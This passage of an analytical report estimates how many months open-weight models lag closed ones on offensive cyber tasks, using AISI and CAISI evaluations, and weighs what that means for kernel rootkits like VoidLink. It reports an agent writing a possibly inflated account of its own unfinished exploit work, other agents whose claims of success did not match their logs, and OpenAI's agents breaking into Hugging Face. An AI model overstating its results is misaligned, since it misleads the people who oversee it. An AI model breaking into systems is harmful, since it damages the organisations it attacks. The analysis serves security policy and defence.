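The best open-weight models don't fit on an ordinary computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times as much as a PC with 32 gigabytes has. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud. An espionage group can buy or rent such hardware, but a novice would probably have to rent it, which would leave payment records with the cloud company.

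Open-weight models are cheap to use when someone else hosts them. AISI estimated that, at developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A private copy could cost much more, because its owner pays for the hardware even when it is idle. Narrow training can sometimes make up for a model's small size. Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* showed in 2025 that a small model could outperform far larger general ones at one user-mode malware task.

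The user also needs enough skill to set up the model, connect it to agent software and judge its work. That rules out many beginners, but not the Linux programmers without kernel experience whom Elastic had in mind when it wrote about VoidLink.

Reliability is a bigger problem. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment of Kimi K3, the model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts. If that were its true success rate, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. But with only ten attempts to go on, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. On a real network, each failed attempt also gives active defenders another chance to notice the attack.

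### Kimi K3 and the macOS kernel

*Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) describes how the security researcher Matt Suiche had an AI agent running Kimi K3 attempt a public challenge to exploit a known flaw in the macOS kernel and gain root on an up-to-date system. After five days, including 43 hours of active work, the agent had reached several intermediate goals. But its attempt to go further left the system unstable, and it never gained root.

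The agent wrote this account itself, and wrote that finishing the job would take luck or a different starting point, but no new insight. Its assessment of its own unfinished work deserves caution, especially since Sophos found that other agents' claims of success didn't match their recorded tests. The agent also wrote that Suiche made none of the technical choices and acted more like a reviewer. But he told it when it had reached a dead end and when to look at the crash logs, and a novice might not have known to do either.

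The trial suggests that an open-weight model can keep working on a kernel problem for days and learn from crashes, which writing a rootkit would also require. It doesn't show whether Kimi K3 could write one. According to the agent, an Anthropic or OpenAI model would have refused to continue early on. If that's right, Kimi K3 was more useful for this task than a better model with safeguards would have been, even though it got only partway.

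### How AISI measured the lag

AISI estimated how many months open-weight models trail closed ones by comparing the release dates of models that performed about equally well. It compared two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and exploitation. Models had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so the set is better for comparing models on ordinary security work than on the hardest problems.

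The second kind of test was a simulated network attack. In one simulation, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulations. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long job. Both abilities would matter to someone using a model to build a rootkit over several weeks.

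AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. This seems to slightly understate V4-Pro's lag. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier, so its lag on this test must be more than seven months. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

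AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 matched a model from just before those jumps. The jumps matter a lot for kernel work because Opus 4.6 exploited only one of the 193 Linux kernel flaws in ExploitGym, while GPT-5.5 exploited 22. An open-weight model could be four months behind on hacking in general and still be almost useless for writing kernel exploits.

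### Newer models and other estimates

AISI's study left out Kimi K3, whose parameters Moonshot hadn't yet published. In the later joint assessment, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 in The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps with the same token limit. By that comparison, Kimi K3 was about five months behind US models in July.

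The gap was wider on ExploitBench, the test based on known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. UK AISI / CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32%, but the model didn't produce a full exploit for any of the 41 flaws. A full exploit lets the attacker run any code. The best US models, tested with their external safeguards off, produced full exploits for an average of 20 flaws. Even Opus 4.8, the older model that handles requests Fable 5.1 blocks, had scored 38% in CAISI's tests.

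The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. A US official has accused Moonshot of distillation, or training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced attack requests, so Kimi K3 would have learned little from those answers about writing exploits. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also slow open-weight models' progress at writing exploits. But the accusation is unproven, and writing exploits may be harder to learn than other skills.

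The weakness may not have lasted long. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a later open-weight model, produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, starting from published security fixes that hadn't yet reached users.

Other estimates of the lag vary with what the researchers measured:

| Source | Open-weight model | Measure | Months behind |
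|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber capability | About 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General capability | About 6 |

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier on an index of cyber tests. That is at the upper end of AISI's range, so the lag may have stopped shrinking, although the two methods differ too much to be sure. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, found an average lag of only four months in general capability between January and May 2026. Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) reports that CAISI estimated that model's lag at about eight months across several fields.

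Writing a rootkit takes programming skill as well as hacking skill, and open-weight models may be further behind at programming than at cyber tasks. In a private CAISI test, models rewrite a program in another programming language. Because the test is private, models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. CAISI says GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which it had matched on cyber tasks.

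Two tests from late 2026 suggest a much smaller gap. In one, the evaluation company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a restricted OpenAI model met 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model met 73%. The DeepSeek model cost $2–3 per attempt, compared with $17–46 for OpenAI's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that in a security vendor's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in web applications, more than any of the five closed models tested.

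The results may differ because the tests differ in difficulty. If most models can find a planted web flaw, a better model can't score much higher on that test. In the harder of Vals' two scenarios, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21. Kernel programming is probably closer in difficulty to the harder tasks, but neither test included it.

### When an open-weight model could have written VoidLink

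A lag in months is easier to interpret as a difference in the length of tasks that models can complete. AISI's February estimate, as reported by Help Net Security, was that this length doubles every 4.7 months for frontier models. If open-weight models follow the same path several months later, then:

frontier task length ÷ open-weight task length = 2^(lag ÷ 4.7)

If open-weight models lag closed models by four months, the best closed model can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open-weight model can. With a lag of seven months, the ratio is about 2.8. When a closed model can complete tasks that take an expert ten hours, the best open-weight model should therefore manage tasks of roughly three and a half to five and a half hours. If task length doubled every eight months, as AISI had estimated earlier, the ratio would be only 1.4 to 1.8.

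The same lag gives a rough date for when an open-weight model could have done the work on VoidLink. The leaked plans begin in late November 2025, so if the developer used a closed model, one available then was good enough. Adding four to seven months puts an equivalent open-weight model between late March and late June 2026. AISI found that V4-Pro equalled Opus 4.5 on short tasks in April and that GLM-5.2 equalled it on the simulated network in June. These results fit the estimate but don't independently confirm it, because AISI derived the lag from the same two models.

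The dates also depend on several assumptions that could be wrong:

- **The developer used a model at the closed frontier.** Nobody has identified the model. TRAE also offered Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, both open-weight. If the developer used one of those, an open-weight model was already good enough in 2025.
- **The lag on cyber tests applies to kernel programming.** CAISI's programming result suggests that the real lag could be longer.
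- **The model mattered more than the person and the tool.** VoidLink's developer had a design, some code and an assistant that managed the work. The same model might have failed with a less capable user or worse agent software.
- **Open-weight models keep up with the trend.** Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded it, so a lag of the same number of months may now represent a larger difference in ability.

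The last problem has become more serious since July. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had taken over a simulated network with much stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Kimi K3 usually does no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on general tests, according to Import AI, so it would probably have failed too.

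This newer lead may matter less for kernel malware than it appears. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had turned off Windows's virtualisation-based security, which HVCI needs. The test also had no human defenders, so it shows little about whether the models can get past the kernel's strongest protections or stay hidden. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

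To help write a rootkit like VoidLink, an open-weight model only needs to match whatever model was good enough in 2025, not Astra. If the calculation is roughly right, open-weight models reached that level by the summer of 2026, and a frontier model with safeguards now adds little for a capable person writing a similar rootkit. It could still add a lot for someone who needs a new kernel exploit, provided they can get past the safeguards.

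### What a few months are worth

One conclusion from the lag is that safeguards on closed models delay attackers by only months. An open-weight model may do by autumn what a closed model refuses to do this spring, and anyone can keep a copy of it permanently. The opposing view is that the delay is valuable because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. As long as the gap persists, each new generation of closed models gives defenders another head start.

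There is some evidence that companies use the time. Anthropic gave 13 large US firms early access to Mythos Preview in April. According to a post reproduced by Mediafax, a study found that these firms then disclosed about 120% more flaws, measured against a group of Chinese technology firms. The gain was only about 40% when measured against large non-Chinese firms, which are probably a better match. This evidence is limited because Anthropic chose the 13 firms and the study counted disclosed flaws rather than protected machines. Still, once an organisation installs the fix for a kernel flaw, attackers can no longer use that flaw against it, whichever model they have.

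A fix helps only after people install it, and publishing one can show attackers where to look for the flaw. Lee's result suggests that attackers can already use open-weight models to exploit flaws before people install the fix. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Many cannot act that quickly. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, the head of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, argues that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

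Defenders benefit from open-weight models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, but Papadatos considers this overstated. An open-weight model may also be the most practical tool for malware analysts whose ordinary work sets off the classifiers on closed models.

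The case for delaying attackers' access to these capabilities is stronger for exploits than for rootkits. An exploit depends on a particular flaw, which the software maker can fix. Once an attacker has root on a Linux machine that accepts unsigned modules, they can install a rootkit without a flaw, so there is nothing to patch. The best defences there are enforced module signing and lockdown mode, which administrators can turn on without a frontier model. A few more months will help only where administrators use the time to do so.
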